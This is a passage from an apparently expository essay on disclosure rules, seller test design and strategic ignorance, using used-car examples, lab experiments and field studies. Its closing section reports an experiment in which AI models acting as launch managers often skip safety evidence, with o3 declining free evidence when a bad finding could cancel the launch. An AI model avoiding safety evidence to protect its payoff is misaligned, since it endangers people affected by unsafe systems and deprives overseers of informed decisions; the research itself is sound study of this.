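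### Why a duty to disclose changes nothing under open testing

So far the dealer has had to report the result of the road test. A dealer who may hide the result still runs the same test and sells 84% of the cars, because buyers saw the dealer take the car out. If there is no certificate, they conclude that the car failed, and they don't buy it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this holds for any preferences and any starting beliefs. A sender who can conceal results but not fake them produces the same set of possible outcomes as one who must reveal everything, provided that the receiver knows which test the sender chose. *Disclosure of endogenous information* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) extended this to tests that cost money and to markets with one or several senders. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) reports that Gentzkow and Kamenica found that senders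 disclose everything they acquire if each can prove exactly what it has learned. A rule requiring this disclosure then has no effect.

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, the same duty stopped sellers from testing at all. The results differ because testing in their model was hidden, and sellers tested only to avoid buyers' suspicion of silence. When testing is open, an untested car arouses no such suspicion, because buyers can see that it is untested. The finding that a duty discourages testing therefore applies to hidden testing, and anyone applying it to a real market should first check whether buyers there can see which goods have been tested.

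Kamenica and Gentzkow's real-world examples of open testing include public taste tests, software trials, clinical trials that must be registered before anyone enrolls, and outside research on smoking commissioned by tobacco companies. A tobacco company can limit how precise a study will be, but may find the result hard to suppress afterwards. Where testing isn't open, their result still gives the most a seller can earn from any way of communicating with buyers. Buyers can also benefit from hearing from several sellers. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that competition between senders who choose their tests publicly tends to increase how much they reveal.

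### The minimum principle

For most used cars, though, buyers can't see whether the owner has had the car inspected. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, worked out which test a seller will choose when buyers learn of the choice only if the seller shows them a result. In their model, buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth, and the seller starts out knowing no more than they do. Every test has some chance of giving no result, so a seller who gets a bad result can claim to have no result.

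Say that any test of the car gives no result 25% of the time, perhaps because the report isn't ready before the sale. The owner can use a full test, which always catches the fault when it works, or a lax test that passes half of the faulty cars. If buyers expect the full test, the silence price is about $6,211, as it was when a quarter of owners were uninformed by chance. If buyers expect the lax test, only half as many owners have a failure to hide (11.25% of all owners instead of 22.5%), and the silence price is

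(0.25 × $8,200 + 0.1125 × $4,000) / 0.3625 ≈ $6,897.

A car that passes the lax test sells for about $8,941, because some of the cars that pass are faulty.

An owner whom buyers correctly believe to be using the lax test gets $8,200 on average. If this owner secretly switches to the full test, the owner can prove that the car is sound and collect $10,000 with probability 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. Otherwise the owner says nothing, and buyers, who still assume the lax test, pay $6,897. The average is then 0.525 × $10,000 + 0.475 × $6,897 ≈ $8,526, a gain of $326, so buyers can't go on expecting the lax test. If they expect the full test instead, an owner who secretly uses the lax one gets only about $7,951, so no owner wants to switch.

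If buyers had noticed the switch, they would have lowered the silence price to $6,211 and the owner would have averaged $8,200 again. Because they didn't notice, the owner received $686 too much whenever the owner stayed silent, which was 47.5% of the time. This raised the owner's average by about $326 (0.475 × $686). Any unnoticed switch to a test with a lower silence price benefits the seller in the same way. The only test a seller can stick with is therefore the one with the lowest silence price, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle. Under this principle, which extends the unraveling argument, buyers read silence in the worst way that the available tests allow.

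Owners will pay for the test even though, on average, it leaves nobody better off than if no one tested. If buyers expect the full test, an owner who runs none receives $6,211, so the owner would pay up to $1,989 to test. If buyers expect no test, the owner would pay at most 0.525 × ($10,000 − $8,200) = $945. When the fee is between $945 and $1,989, whether owners test depends on what buyers expect, much as it did with the perfectly reliable inspection.

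Hidden testing thus pushes sellers toward accurate and reliable tests, contrary to what the fixed-price dealer example suggests. But accuracy and reliability can conflict. Suppose a quicker version of the lax test gives no result only 10% of the time. Its silence price is (0.1 × $8,200 + 0.135 × $4,000) / 0.235 ≈ $5,787, which is lower than the full test's. Owners will choose it, even though it passes half of the faulty cars.

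### Why pass/fail tests win, and why they are too easy

With only two kinds of car, a full test is already a pass/fail test. The earlier example of goods whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 helps show why sellers would prefer pass/fail tests more generally. Tests again give no result a quarter of the time. A test that measures quality exactly has a silence price of 33.3, because the seller's position is the same as when a quarter of sellers were uninformed by chance. If a certificate stating only that quality is above 33.3 replaces the exact measurement, the same sellers stay silent, so the silence price is still 33.3.

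The seller therefore gains nothing from the finer grades, which would separate the passing goods worth 40 from those worth 90 but leave the average price the same. If an exact measurement costs slightly more than a certificate, or is slightly less likely to be ready in time, sellers will choose the certificate.

DeMarzo and colleagues then asked whether sellers set the right pass mark, judging a test by how close it brings prices to true values. Goods that pass at 33.3 sell for 66.7, their average quality. An item of quality 35 also sells for 66.7, but prices would be more accurate if it failed and sold at the silence price, which is much closer to its worth. The best pass mark, 57.7 on this scale, lies halfway between the price of a certified item and the silence price. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that the best pass mark is always higher than the one sellers choose.

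| Pass mark | Price with a certificate | Silence price | Average squared pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 (sellers' choice) | 66.7 | 33.3 | 556 |
| 57.7 (most accurate) | 78.9 | 36.6 | 447 |

A regulator could get the better result by banning any pass mark below 57.7. Sellers would then choose 57.7, because the minimum principle rules out stricter tests, which would have a higher silence price.

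The extra accuracy alone benefits neither side on average, because sellers average 50 under either standard and buyers pay what they expect to get. DeMarzo and colleagues point to cases where accuracy can be useful because somebody acts on the information, such as a manager who decides how much to invest in a project, or customers with different tastes who all face a regulated price.

A minimum standard can also save money on testing. When the cost of a test differs from seller to seller, those with high costs don't test, and sellers with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for them. In one example DeMarzo and colleagues computed, the asset is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and the average cost of a test is 0.20. About 47% of sellers take the test and receive 0.57 on average before paying for it, compared with 0.44, the silence price, for sellers who show no result. Raising the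 pass mark a little increases the silence price, so fewer sellers pay for a test. Fewer tests mean less information, but this loss is tiny at first because the mark sellers choose is the one that makes the silence price lowest, and a small change from that mark hardly affects the price.

In an extension, DeMarzo and colleagues let the seller have some private information before choosing a test. They describe an outcome in which sellers with bad private news follow the minimum principle, while those with good news set themselves apart by choosing a test that is harder to pass. A certificate from an easy test would then be mildly bad news about the seller.

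### Evidence that costs more when it reveals more

DeMarzo and colleagues assume that a seller pays the same for any test. In practice, a more thorough examination usually costs more. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's (2022) *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, the seller can choose a test with any level of detail but pays more for a more detailed one, and then decides whether to pay a fee to have the finding certified.

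In this model, the seller investigates nothing if buyers can see what it investigates, because evidence costs money and can't raise the average price. When buyers can't see this, the seller is tempted to investigate secretly, and does so if evidence and certification are cheap enough. Buyers benefit from knowing more, so they never do worse under hidden testing than under visible testing, and they do strictly better whenever the seller learns anything.

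The evidence is always crude, though. The seller learns only whether quality is high enough to certify. In the example with quality from 0 to 100 and a certification fee of 10, sellers who knew their quality exactly stayed silent if it was below 20 and otherwise disclosed it exactly. If sellers have to buy their evidence, they learn only whether quality is above 20, even as the price of evidence approaches zero, and every certified item sells for 60. Buyers therefore learn much less when sellers' information is cheap than when it is free.

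Surprisingly, buyers are better off when certification carries a small fee than when it is free. Suppose buyers expect sellers to hide a certain bad finding. A seller who reached that finding could look slightly further at almost no cost, then certify the new result if it was a little better and hide it if it was a little worse. With free certification this is always worth doing, so no seller would stop at the finding buyers expect, and their expectation can't be right. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that in the only outcome left, sellers learn nothing and have that certified. A small fee prevents this because a slight improvement is no longer worth certifying. A large fee doesn't help buyers, because sellers won't pay it. On this scale, none would pay 50 or more.

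### Unreliable tests

Shishkin studied a seller who both chooses a product's test and decides whether to disclose the result. The buyer has a private alternative, so the chance of a sale rises with the product's expected quality, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Concavification suggests that such a seller should reveal details about poor goods and group the good ones together. But the test yields proof only some of the time, so the seller can and will hide bad results. If tests often fail to yield proof, the seller chooses a simple pass/fail test. If they rarely fail, the best test has a top grade, a bottom grade and exact measurements in between.

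In the pass/fail range, more reliable tests raise the pass mark if buyers can see the seller's choice of test (open testing) and lower it if they can't (hidden testing). Under open testing, a seller with an unreliable test sets an easy mark so that any result is usually worth showing, and can set a harder one as reliability improves. Under hidden testing, the mark starts higher, but more reliable tests make buyers more suspicious of silence. This worsens a silent seller's prospects, so the seller lowers the mark to pass more goods. The gap between the two marks narrows as reliability improves, and once tests are reliable enough for the more detailed grading, it no longer matters whether buyers can see the choice.

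Escudé reached a related conclusion for hidden learning that costs nothing. Shishkin notes that a seller with a limited ability to misreport still reveals everything it has learned. Much of the effect of keeping the choice of test secret therefore depends on the chance that the seller has no result to show.

### Secret extra tests

A dealer whose car fails a road test can test it again. If the fault comes and goes, the car may pass the second time, and the dealer can show buyers only that result. Buyers who know that this happens will discount the certificate, but that need not hurt the dealer. Suppose everyone knows that the dealer drives each car twice and reports the better result. The dealer can switch to a longer drive, which a faulty car has only a 27% chance of passing. The chance that a faulty car passes at least once in two independent attempts is 1 − 0.73² ≈ 46.7%, the same as for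 a single run of the shorter test, so 84% of the cars still sell. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) proves that a seller who cares only about what the buyer does can always find such a test. The paper also models a seller who hides the number of tests, their design and their results, and identifies a simple condition under which that seller can still do as well as if it had publicly committed to one test.

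The seller's prospects are worse in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026). The seller runs a first test in public, then may run more in secret and report whichever results it likes. Only the seller knows how many extra tests it can run. If buyers also knew the number, the seller could show that it was hiding nothing by running that many meaningless tests and reporting all the results. When buyers don't know the number, the seller may be unable to show this.

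Dai and colleagues' example is abstract, but we can illustrate it with a fleet buyer. The buyer orders no cars of a new model if the chance that it is sound is below 1/3, two if the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if it is higher. The chance starts at 20%. The seller's best public test passes every sound model and half of the faulty ones. After a pass, the model is sound with probability 1/3, just enough for the buyer to order two. With this test the seller sells 1.2 cars on average, compared with 0.6 if it revealed whether the model was sound.

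Now suppose that half of all sellers can secretly run one more test, which settles whether the model is sound. After passing the first test, they would run the second and show a good result to raise the order from two to three. They would hide a bad result to keep the order of two. But the buyer can infer that a seller who shows only the first pass is less likely to have a sound model. The chance falls back to 20%, and the buyer orders nothing. By Dai and colleagues' formula, the seller can average at most 1.05 cars in any equilibrium. In this example, the ability to run secret tests reduces sellers' sales by about an eighth.

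The dealer with the fixed price doesn't have this problem. A buyer who has seen a pass already does what the dealer wants, so there is nothing to gain from a further test, and a fail proves that the car is faulty, which no later test can undo. Dai and colleagues show that a seller can get the full benefit of its public test however uncertain buyers are, if no result leaves it wishing that it could prove more. (They prove this for settings where a better state always means a better response from the buyer.)

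The two papers' conclusions differ partly because they allow buyers different beliefs after seeing something unexpected. Arieli and Stewart's approach lets a buyer keep doubting that a car is sound after seeing conclusive proof, if nobody expected the proof to appear. Dai and colleagues rule this out, which seems the better assumption for a buyer holding an inspection report.

The practice does occur. Drug companies run further trials after a drug is on the market. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which counted 4,209 trials whose results were legally due and found that sponsors had reported about 41% of them within the one-year limit.

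### What depends on buyers seeing the test

The car example has four versions, depending on how the price is set and whether buyers can see the seller's choice of test. The table shows what the seller does under each disclosure rule, assuming a small testing fee.

| | Buyers see the choice of test | Buyers don't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, voluntary disclosure | Lax road test, 84% sold | Lax road test, 84% sold |
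| Fixed price, duty to disclose | Lax road test, 84% sold | Lax road test, 84% sold |
| Price follows expected value, voluntary disclosure | No test | Full test |
| Price follows expected value, duty to disclose | No test | No test |

At the fixed price, neither secrecy nor the disclosure rule makes any difference. An untested car doesn't sell, so the dealer has to show a pass, and buyers can see from the certificate which test the car passed. This assumes the dealer can't secretly repeat the test. A duty to disclose does nothing about the 14 faulty cars in every 100 that pass, because the dealer knows no more about them than buyers do. A rule about what the test must detect would do more.

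When the price follows expected value, the seller tests only where testing is hidden and silence is legal, as in the $500 inspection. Making testing visible can therefore stop the seller from testing, a drawback that advocates of transparency could easily overlook.

That one case also depends most on the buyer's reasoning, because owners test there only to avoid the low price buyers pay when a seller stays silent. If buyers treated silence as uninformative and kept paying $8,200, an owner who secretly ran the full test would gain $945 before the fee, at the buyers' expense.

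## What experiments and markets show about people

When disclosure is voluntary, the car's owner pays for an inspection only because buyers will be suspicious of an owner who shows them nothing. In experiments, people are less suspicious of silence than they should be, and those who stay silent profit from it.

### A game about silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, reduced the disclosure problem to a guessing game, which 212 students at New York University played for 45 rounds each. Each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it or stay silent but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Players took both roles, changed partners at random and got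 no feedback between rounds.

If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1. The table shows how often senders reported each number in New York and in a repeat of the experiment with 120 people at Harvard.

| Secret number | Reported, New York | Reported, Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 77.9% |
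| 4 | Over 97% | 92.6% |
| 5 | Over 97% | 92.8% |

The New York senders who hid a 2 did about as well as they would have by reporting it, because receivers who heard nothing guessed 2.02 on average. Those guesses were too high, since the hidden numbers averaged only 1.58. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, so on average receivers made a little over two-thirds of the correction they should have made. Individuals differed a lot, with about a fifth of the guesses at 1 and 18% at 3.

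People seem to know which senders hide their numbers but have trouble working out how low those numbers are. At Harvard, Jin and colleagues asked players how often senders reported each number, and the answers implied that hidden numbers were about 0.35 lower than the players had usually guessed. In New York, 38 players guessed numbers they had hidden themselves in earlier rounds, and they still guessed 0.34 too high.

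Some receivers may have guessed low to punish senders for not reporting, rather than because of what they inferred from the silence. When 26 players guessed again in a version where the guess no longer affected the sender's pay, their guesses rose by 0.27, and four of them went from 1 to 3. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that some receivers had been punishing senders. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the average guess may overstate how well people reason about silence.

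Feedback nearly eliminated the problem. In a separate group of 34, players learned the true number after every round, and by the last ten rounds they guessed 1.23 on average when they heard nothing. Earlier experiments had usually given feedback like this and had come close to full unraveling. The version without feedback is a better guide to used-car sales, since most people buy a car only every few years and may never find out what the seller knew. Showing players how often senders had reported and hidden each number was more practical, and it raised the share of 2s that senders reported from 45.5% to 73.9%. Telling players only the average of the reported numbers didn't help.

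Sellers need to know how trusting buyers are in order to exploit that trust, and they seem to know. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

### What trusting buyers are worth to a seller

In the game, the average guess lay 31% of the way from the correct answer to the answer of someone who infers nothing from silence. Suppose car buyers make an error of the same size. If every owner is informed and may stay silent, the correct price for a car whose owner says nothing is $4,000, and a buyer who infers nothing from the silence pays $8,200. Buyers 31% of the way between the two pay about $5,300, so an owner who hides a fault gets about $1,300 more than the car is worth.

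Trusting buyers help an owner who has never inspected more than one who has. Each extra dollar on the silence price is worth a full dollar to the owner who hasn't inspected, but only 30 cents on average to one who has, because an owner with a clean report doesn't sell at the silence price. The most an owner would pay for an inspection therefore falls from $4,200 to about $3,290. The owner still inspects at a $500 fee and hides a bad report, but a fee between those two amounts could lead the owner to skip the inspection.

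Under a duty to disclose, buyers' trust matters most for owners who already suspect a fault. In the earlier market where a quarter of owners put the chance of a fault at 60%, an uninspected car was worth $6,400 to a buyer who reasoned correctly. Buyers who made the error seen in the game would pay about $6,960. A worried owner would net $5,900 by inspecting, so the buyers' error raises the owner's gain from not inspecting from $500 to about $1,060.

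These calculations use a number from a game in which the sender always knows the truth. A car buyer has the harder problem of allowing for sellers who never checked for defects, so the error could be larger or smaller than in the game.

Evidence from real markets also suggests that buyers don't assume the worst when sellers stay silent. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) cites two studies of compulsory disclosure. After Los Angeles County required restaurants to post hygiene grades in the late 1990s, their sales became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. After US law required standard nutrition labels on all salad dressings, the fattiest ones lost sales. If diners and shoppers had already drawn the right conclusion from silence, the grades and labels should have changed little.

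Buyers would sometimes be wrong to assume the worst about a silent seller. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), which summarizes two other studies, top-ranked business schools are the least likely to disclose their rank, and mid-ranked schools are the most likely to. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings also tend not to display them. A famous school can rely on its reputation, but a private owner selling one used car has no such reputation, so the owner's silence is a better sign of trouble.

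Buyers also have difficulty interpreting evidence that a seller has selected, although models of test choice assume that they interpret it correctly. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online market with 802 participants, some of whom sold lottery tickets to others. One ticket had an 80% chance of paying nothing, a 19% chance of paying 10 coins and a 1% chance of paying 120, for an average value of 3.1 coins. Depending on the version of the experiment, sellers could show buyers the five best results out of 400 draws, or merge the chance of the top prize with that of the middle one. The experimenters told buyers exactly how the five results were selected. More than 80% of sellers used such a presentation when they could, and buyers were willing to pay up to six times a ticket's average value.

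A duty to disclose doesn't remove this problem. In another experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and mostly profited from them, because receivers overestimated their ability to work out the answer.

### Avoiding knowledge when there is no price to protect

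In all of these experiments, the person with something to hide already knows what it is. Psychologists and economists have studied the choice not to know mainly in settings where one person divides money with another.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), describes the standard version, the moral wiggle room game designed by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007). The player chooses between option A, which pays the player $6, and option B, which pays the player $5. Another person gets $5 from one option and $1 from the other, but the player doesn't know which, so taking the extra dollar may or may not hurt them. Players can click a button to find out for free, but 44% chose without clicking it. This surprised researchers because players who knew from the start that giving up the dollar would help the other person had been fairly generous.

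The result has held up well. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 published articles that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the largest analysis of such experiments, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and estimates that 40% of people avoid easily available information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

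But the share varies widely, from 16% to 73% in the articles that Grossman and Hua pooled, and small changes in design can have large effects. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was far more common when it was the default than when players had to choose actively, and rarest when the default was to see the payoffs. Asking for the two decisions on separate screens reduced ignorance in one study but made almost no difference in another. Some players are probably just not paying attention, so the 40% probably includes people who didn't deliberately look away.

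At least part of the behavior does seem to be deliberate. Grossman and Hua report that people often seek the same kind of information when it wouldn't put them under any moral pressure, and that some stay ignorant even when it costs them money. Grossman and van der Weele (2017) used the game to study self-signaling, the idea that people judge their own character by watching what they do. Taking $6 after learning that it costs somebody else $4 is clear evidence of selfishness. Taking it without having looked is weaker evidence, and so easier to live with. Vu and colleagues also found evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to keep a good opinion of themselves. (Ignorance can also protect people from being blamed by others, which is closer to a seller's worry about reputation.)

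The car owner in the seller models avoids the inspection only to protect the price. If the law allows silence, that owner inspects and hides a bad result. A person protecting their self-image might skip the inspection even then, because hiding a known fault is harder to excuse than never having checked.

Suppose an owner would feel as bad about knowingly hiding the fault as about losing $3,000, and that buyers expect no inspections and pay $8,200. Inspecting would be worth 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × ($8,200 − $3,000) − $500 = $8,060 to this owner, $140 less than not inspecting. An owner who didn't mind hiding the fault would gain $760 by inspecting. The first owner's conscience discourages inspection in much the same way that a duty to disclose does in the price model, even though this owner would hide the fault if they found it.

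People who avoid information so they won't feel responsible probably need a different remedy from sellers who avoid it to protect a price. Changing the default on a screen might sway someone who only wants an excuse not to look, but it seems unlikely to sway an owner who stands to lose $4,200 from a bad report. The moral wiggle room experiments show that many people will pass up free information to avoid feeling responsible, and researchers have since looked for this behavior in AI models. The experiments don't measure how many sellers would pass it up to protect a price.

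### Does a duty to disclose reduce testing?

There is little direct evidence on this question, and the closest laboratory test is about health insurance. Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2019), in *How Is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected by Genetic Testing?*, compared two rules for people who can take a genetic test before buying insurance. One rule requires them to show insurers the result, while the other lets them hide it and claim they didn't take the test. They face the same problem as the car owner, with the insurer in place of the buyer.

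The researchers gave 67 master's students in Toulouse sealed envelopes, half containing a green card for low risk and half a red card for high risk. Opening the envelope stood for taking the test. In each of 20 tasks, students chose between opening the envelope, which was a gamble, and leaving it shut for a sure payment. The tasks combined four test costs with five assumptions about how many customers who appeared untested were hiding bad news. The instructions didn't mention health or insurance. Far fewer students chose the test when they would have had to reveal the result, and most refused it under that rule even at the lowest cost.

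The size of the gain from testing matters, so the table gives the average gain, calculated from the amounts in the experiment, under each of the two extreme assumptions about customers who show no result.

| Cost of the test | Must reveal the result | May hide it, nobody else is hiding bad news | May hide it, everyone silent has bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | −€0.20 | €2.60 | €5.40 |
| €4 | −€2.20 | €0.60 | €3.40 |
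| €6 | −€4.20 | −€1.40 | €1.40 |
| €8 | −€6.20 | −€3.40 | −€0.60 |

A student who had to reveal the result lost money on average by taking the test, at every test price in the experiment, and also took on risk. The information was worth only €1.80, because it let low-risk people, half of the total, skip a €3.60 precaution. So the students who refused were declining tests that cost more than they were worth. Bardey and colleagues confirmed that people respond to a duty to disclose as the theory predicts, but their experiment doesn't show that the duty discourages worthwhile tests. It also had no human insurers. The researchers used their model to set the insurance prices, so nobody had to decide what to infer about a customer with no result.

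Field data on genetic testing also support the idea that people test more when they control who learns the result. Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, compared testing for cancer risks across US states with different privacy laws. Testing spread more where the law gave patients control over whether others could pass on their results. The later journal version also reports that rules requiring notice of the privacy risks deterred testing. But patients may care about privacy for reasons unrelated to insurance premiums, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways.

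Lead paint in American homes should be the best natural experiment on sellers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Lead-Based Paint Disclosure Rule (Section 1018 of Title X)*, the rule covers homes built before 1978. Sellers and landlords must disclose what they know about lead, but they don't have to test for it. Home buyers get a chance to order their own inspection.

Zhao (2017), in *Environmental Regulation, Pollution, and Public Health*, studied this rule using difference-in-differences, which compares changes in outcomes between people the rule affected and people it didn't. Some families with children moved toward homes without serious lead risks. Landlords did more to remove or contain lead, and blood lead levels fell among children in rented homes. So the duty did some good, which would be hard to explain if all owners had responded by refusing to learn about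 lead in their homes. But these results don't show how often owners tested. Owners could have tested less while buyers tested more, or the publicity could have prompted landlords to repaint without testing.

Owners have a financial reason to avoid finding lead. *Legacies of Lead* (Irwin, 2020) studied a program that rated neighborhoods by their risk of lead contamination, and compared house prices across the program's boundaries and over time. Information about lead risk lowered the price of high-risk houses by 7.7%, or $23,100 on a $300,000 house. The ratings applied to whole neighborhoods, so a positive test in one house could lower its price by more or less. The study did not measure how many owners avoid testing for this reason.

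To find out whether a duty to disclose changes how much sellers test, researchers would have to count sellers' tests before and after the duty took effect and compare them with tests by similar sellers it didn't cover. Sellers can hide their tests, but records from laboratories or inspectors might reveal them.

### The used-car dealers' campaign

What sellers lobby for is weaker evidence of their motives than such counts would be. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a used-car rule in 1976. In 1982 Congress vetoed a version that required dealers to disclose known defects, and the rule that the commission finally adopted in 1984 left that requirement out. Hotz and Xiao shorten this history when they write that lobbying by the National Automobile Dealers Association in 1976 led to the end of commission rules that required used-car dealers to inspect their cars and disclose the results.

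The campaign shows that dealers expected the rules to cost them money. This counts against complete unraveling, under which compulsory disclosure would hardly have changed prices. The campaign doesn't show why dealers opposed the rules. They may have known about faults and wanted to keep quiet, preferred not to know, or simply objected to paying for inspections. The last is reason enough when an inspection costs $500 and most cars are sound.

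Hotz and Xiao offer another explanation. In their model, two firms sell products that differ in quality and in some other respect, such as location or style. Customers who don't know the quality may stick with whichever firm suits them better. Once they know that both products are good, they are more willing to switch for a lower price, so the firms have to compete harder. Even a firm with an excellent product may therefore prefer that nobody discloses anything, in which case it would lobby against disclosure despite having no defects to hide.

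Other industries have fought the disclosure of information they already had, so they could not have been trying to stay ignorant. The National Restaurant Association strongly opposed the Los Angeles hygiene grades in 1998, although inspectors had already told the restaurants their results. The restaurants stood to lose control over who else found out.

In the theory's simplest car market, sellers were $500 better off under a duty to disclose than under voluntary disclosure. Sellers who want to stay ignorant should therefore accept a duty to disclose what they know but resist a duty to find out. This prediction could help to separate the motives. *Environment / Lead Paint*, from the National Association of Realtors, the trade body for American real estate agents, fits it by opposing compulsory lead testing as part of a sale but supporting disclosure of a property's condition. The used-car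 dealers resisted disclosure of known defects as well, which suggests that they had some to hide. Neither case is proof, since real estate agents also have an obvious interest in quick, cheap sales.

### What each design can establish

A full test of the seller's problem needs people who choose whether to learn, someone who must interpret their silence, and a disclosure rule that varies.

| Evidence | People choose whether to learn | Somebody interprets silence | Disclosure rule varies | What it establishes |
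|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Receivers trust silence too much when they get no feedback |
| Moral wiggle room games | Yes | No | No | Many people avoid free information that might oblige them to be generous |
| Bardey and colleagues | Yes | No, prices are fixed | Yes | People test less when they must reveal the result, at given prices |
| Miller and Tucker | Yes | Possibly | Yes, between states | Patients test more where they control the results |
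| Zhao | Yes, but tests not counted | Yes | Yes, over time | A duty limited to known hazards can still reduce harm |

Only a few changes to Jin and colleagues' game would be needed to fill the gap in the evidence on sellers. Senders would decide in private whether to pay to see the number, and receivers would bid for it instead of guessing. In half of the sessions, senders who had seen the number would have to report it.

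## What experiments on AI agents show

An AI agent selling the car could lie about the fault, keep quiet about a fault it knows of, or never look for one. Most experiments on AI agents tell the agent about the problem at the start, so they can measure whether it lies or keeps quiet, but not whether it would look for the problem. The closest test of whether an agent would look involves launching a product rather than selling one.

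### Looking before a launch

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four AI models play a manager who is about to launch an AI system, such as an emergency triage assistant or a fraud detector. The model first chooses whether to inspect the available safety evidence or launch immediately. If it inspects, it receives a finding and then decides whether to halt the launch, go ahead, or go ahead with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a halted one earns nothing.

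The 900 scenarios cover every combination of five fields of work, three probabilities that the evidence contains a problem, four levels of severity, five inspection costs and three ways of presenting the evidence. The mildest problem is a mislabeled setting that affects nobody, and the worst is a higher error rate for a protected group. Inspecting either costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or may trigger a mandatory review that could cancel the project. Each model went through every scenario five times. The table shows how often the models inspected when the prompt offered them a named report.

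| | All scenarios | Negligible problem | Severe problem | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity had the biggest effect on how often the models inspected. The worst problem, unlike the others, also brings legal trouble, but most of the increase in inspection came between low and medium severity. Cost also mattered a lot. Models inspected less often as the charge rose, except Opus, which hardly changed. When Tafveez took cases in which a model had declined to inspect and made inspection free, the model inspected in at least 91% of them.

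The probability of a problem affected the models' decisions to inspect much less than the payoffs would justify. Suppose every problem would make the launch fail. Inspecting and then halting saves 150 points when there is a problem, so an inspection is worth 15 points if the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points if it is 70%. A manager going by these numbers would give up 30 points to inspect in the second case but not in the first. Raising the chance from 10% to 70% never increased a model's inspection rate by more than 21 percentage points, even though the models weighed expected gains against losses in nearly all of their written explanations.

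Models that inspected rarely ignored a serious finding. When the finding called for a halt, both Claude models always halted, GPT-5.5 halted 94% of the time and o3 88%. The main risk in these scenarios was therefore that a model would never see the evidence.

### Is it the cost of looking or the cost of knowing?

A manager who skips an inspection because it costs 60 points is saving money, whereas a strategically ignorant manager skips it to avoid what would follow from knowing the result. Tafveez separated these motives in a further test with 50 scenarios, some of them chosen because models had been sensitive to how the evidence was presented. Some versions let the model decide what to do with the information. Others required it to fix any problem before the launch, with or without a warning that this might delay or cancel the project.

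| | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty to fix problems, project may be canceled | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the warning about delay or cancellation, the inspection rate went back up to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet. Most of the drop in o3's rate therefore came from the warning, and only a little from the duty itself. When inspecting cost 60 points, adding the duty and the warning raised the rate for two models, from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus. Tafveez suggests that mentioning obligations may make inspection look like part of the procedure rather than optional. This may also explain why Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 nearly always inspected in the main test when asking for the report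 could trigger a mandatory review.

Tafveez concludes that the models generally weren't avoiding evidence to escape the duties it would create. Another AI model sorted the reasons they gave for skipping the inspection, checking first for any claim that ignorance would be useful, and found none. This is weak support, because models' explanations often leave out things that affect their decisions. In a better test, Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection under a duty and removed the duty. GPT-5.5 still skipped the inspection in all 23 of its cases and Sonnet inspected in 2 of its 25, but o3 inspected in 16 of its 25, so Tafveez treats o3 as an exception.

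The exception looks more important if we think about sellers. Tafveez counts avoidance as strategic ignorance only if the duty causes it, and treats a threat to the payoff as a separate explanation. But the car's owner has no objection to disclosure as such. The owner wants to avoid the $4,000 price that follows from it, and this is a threat to the payoff. When o3 turned down free evidence in 60% of cases because a bad finding might cancel the launch, it did what the owner does under a duty to disclose. GPT-5.5 and Opus faced the same threat and always looked. So the test shows a large difference between models, and one of them did avoid knowledge because of its consequences. (It was also the oldest of the four.)

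### What a launch can tell us about a sale

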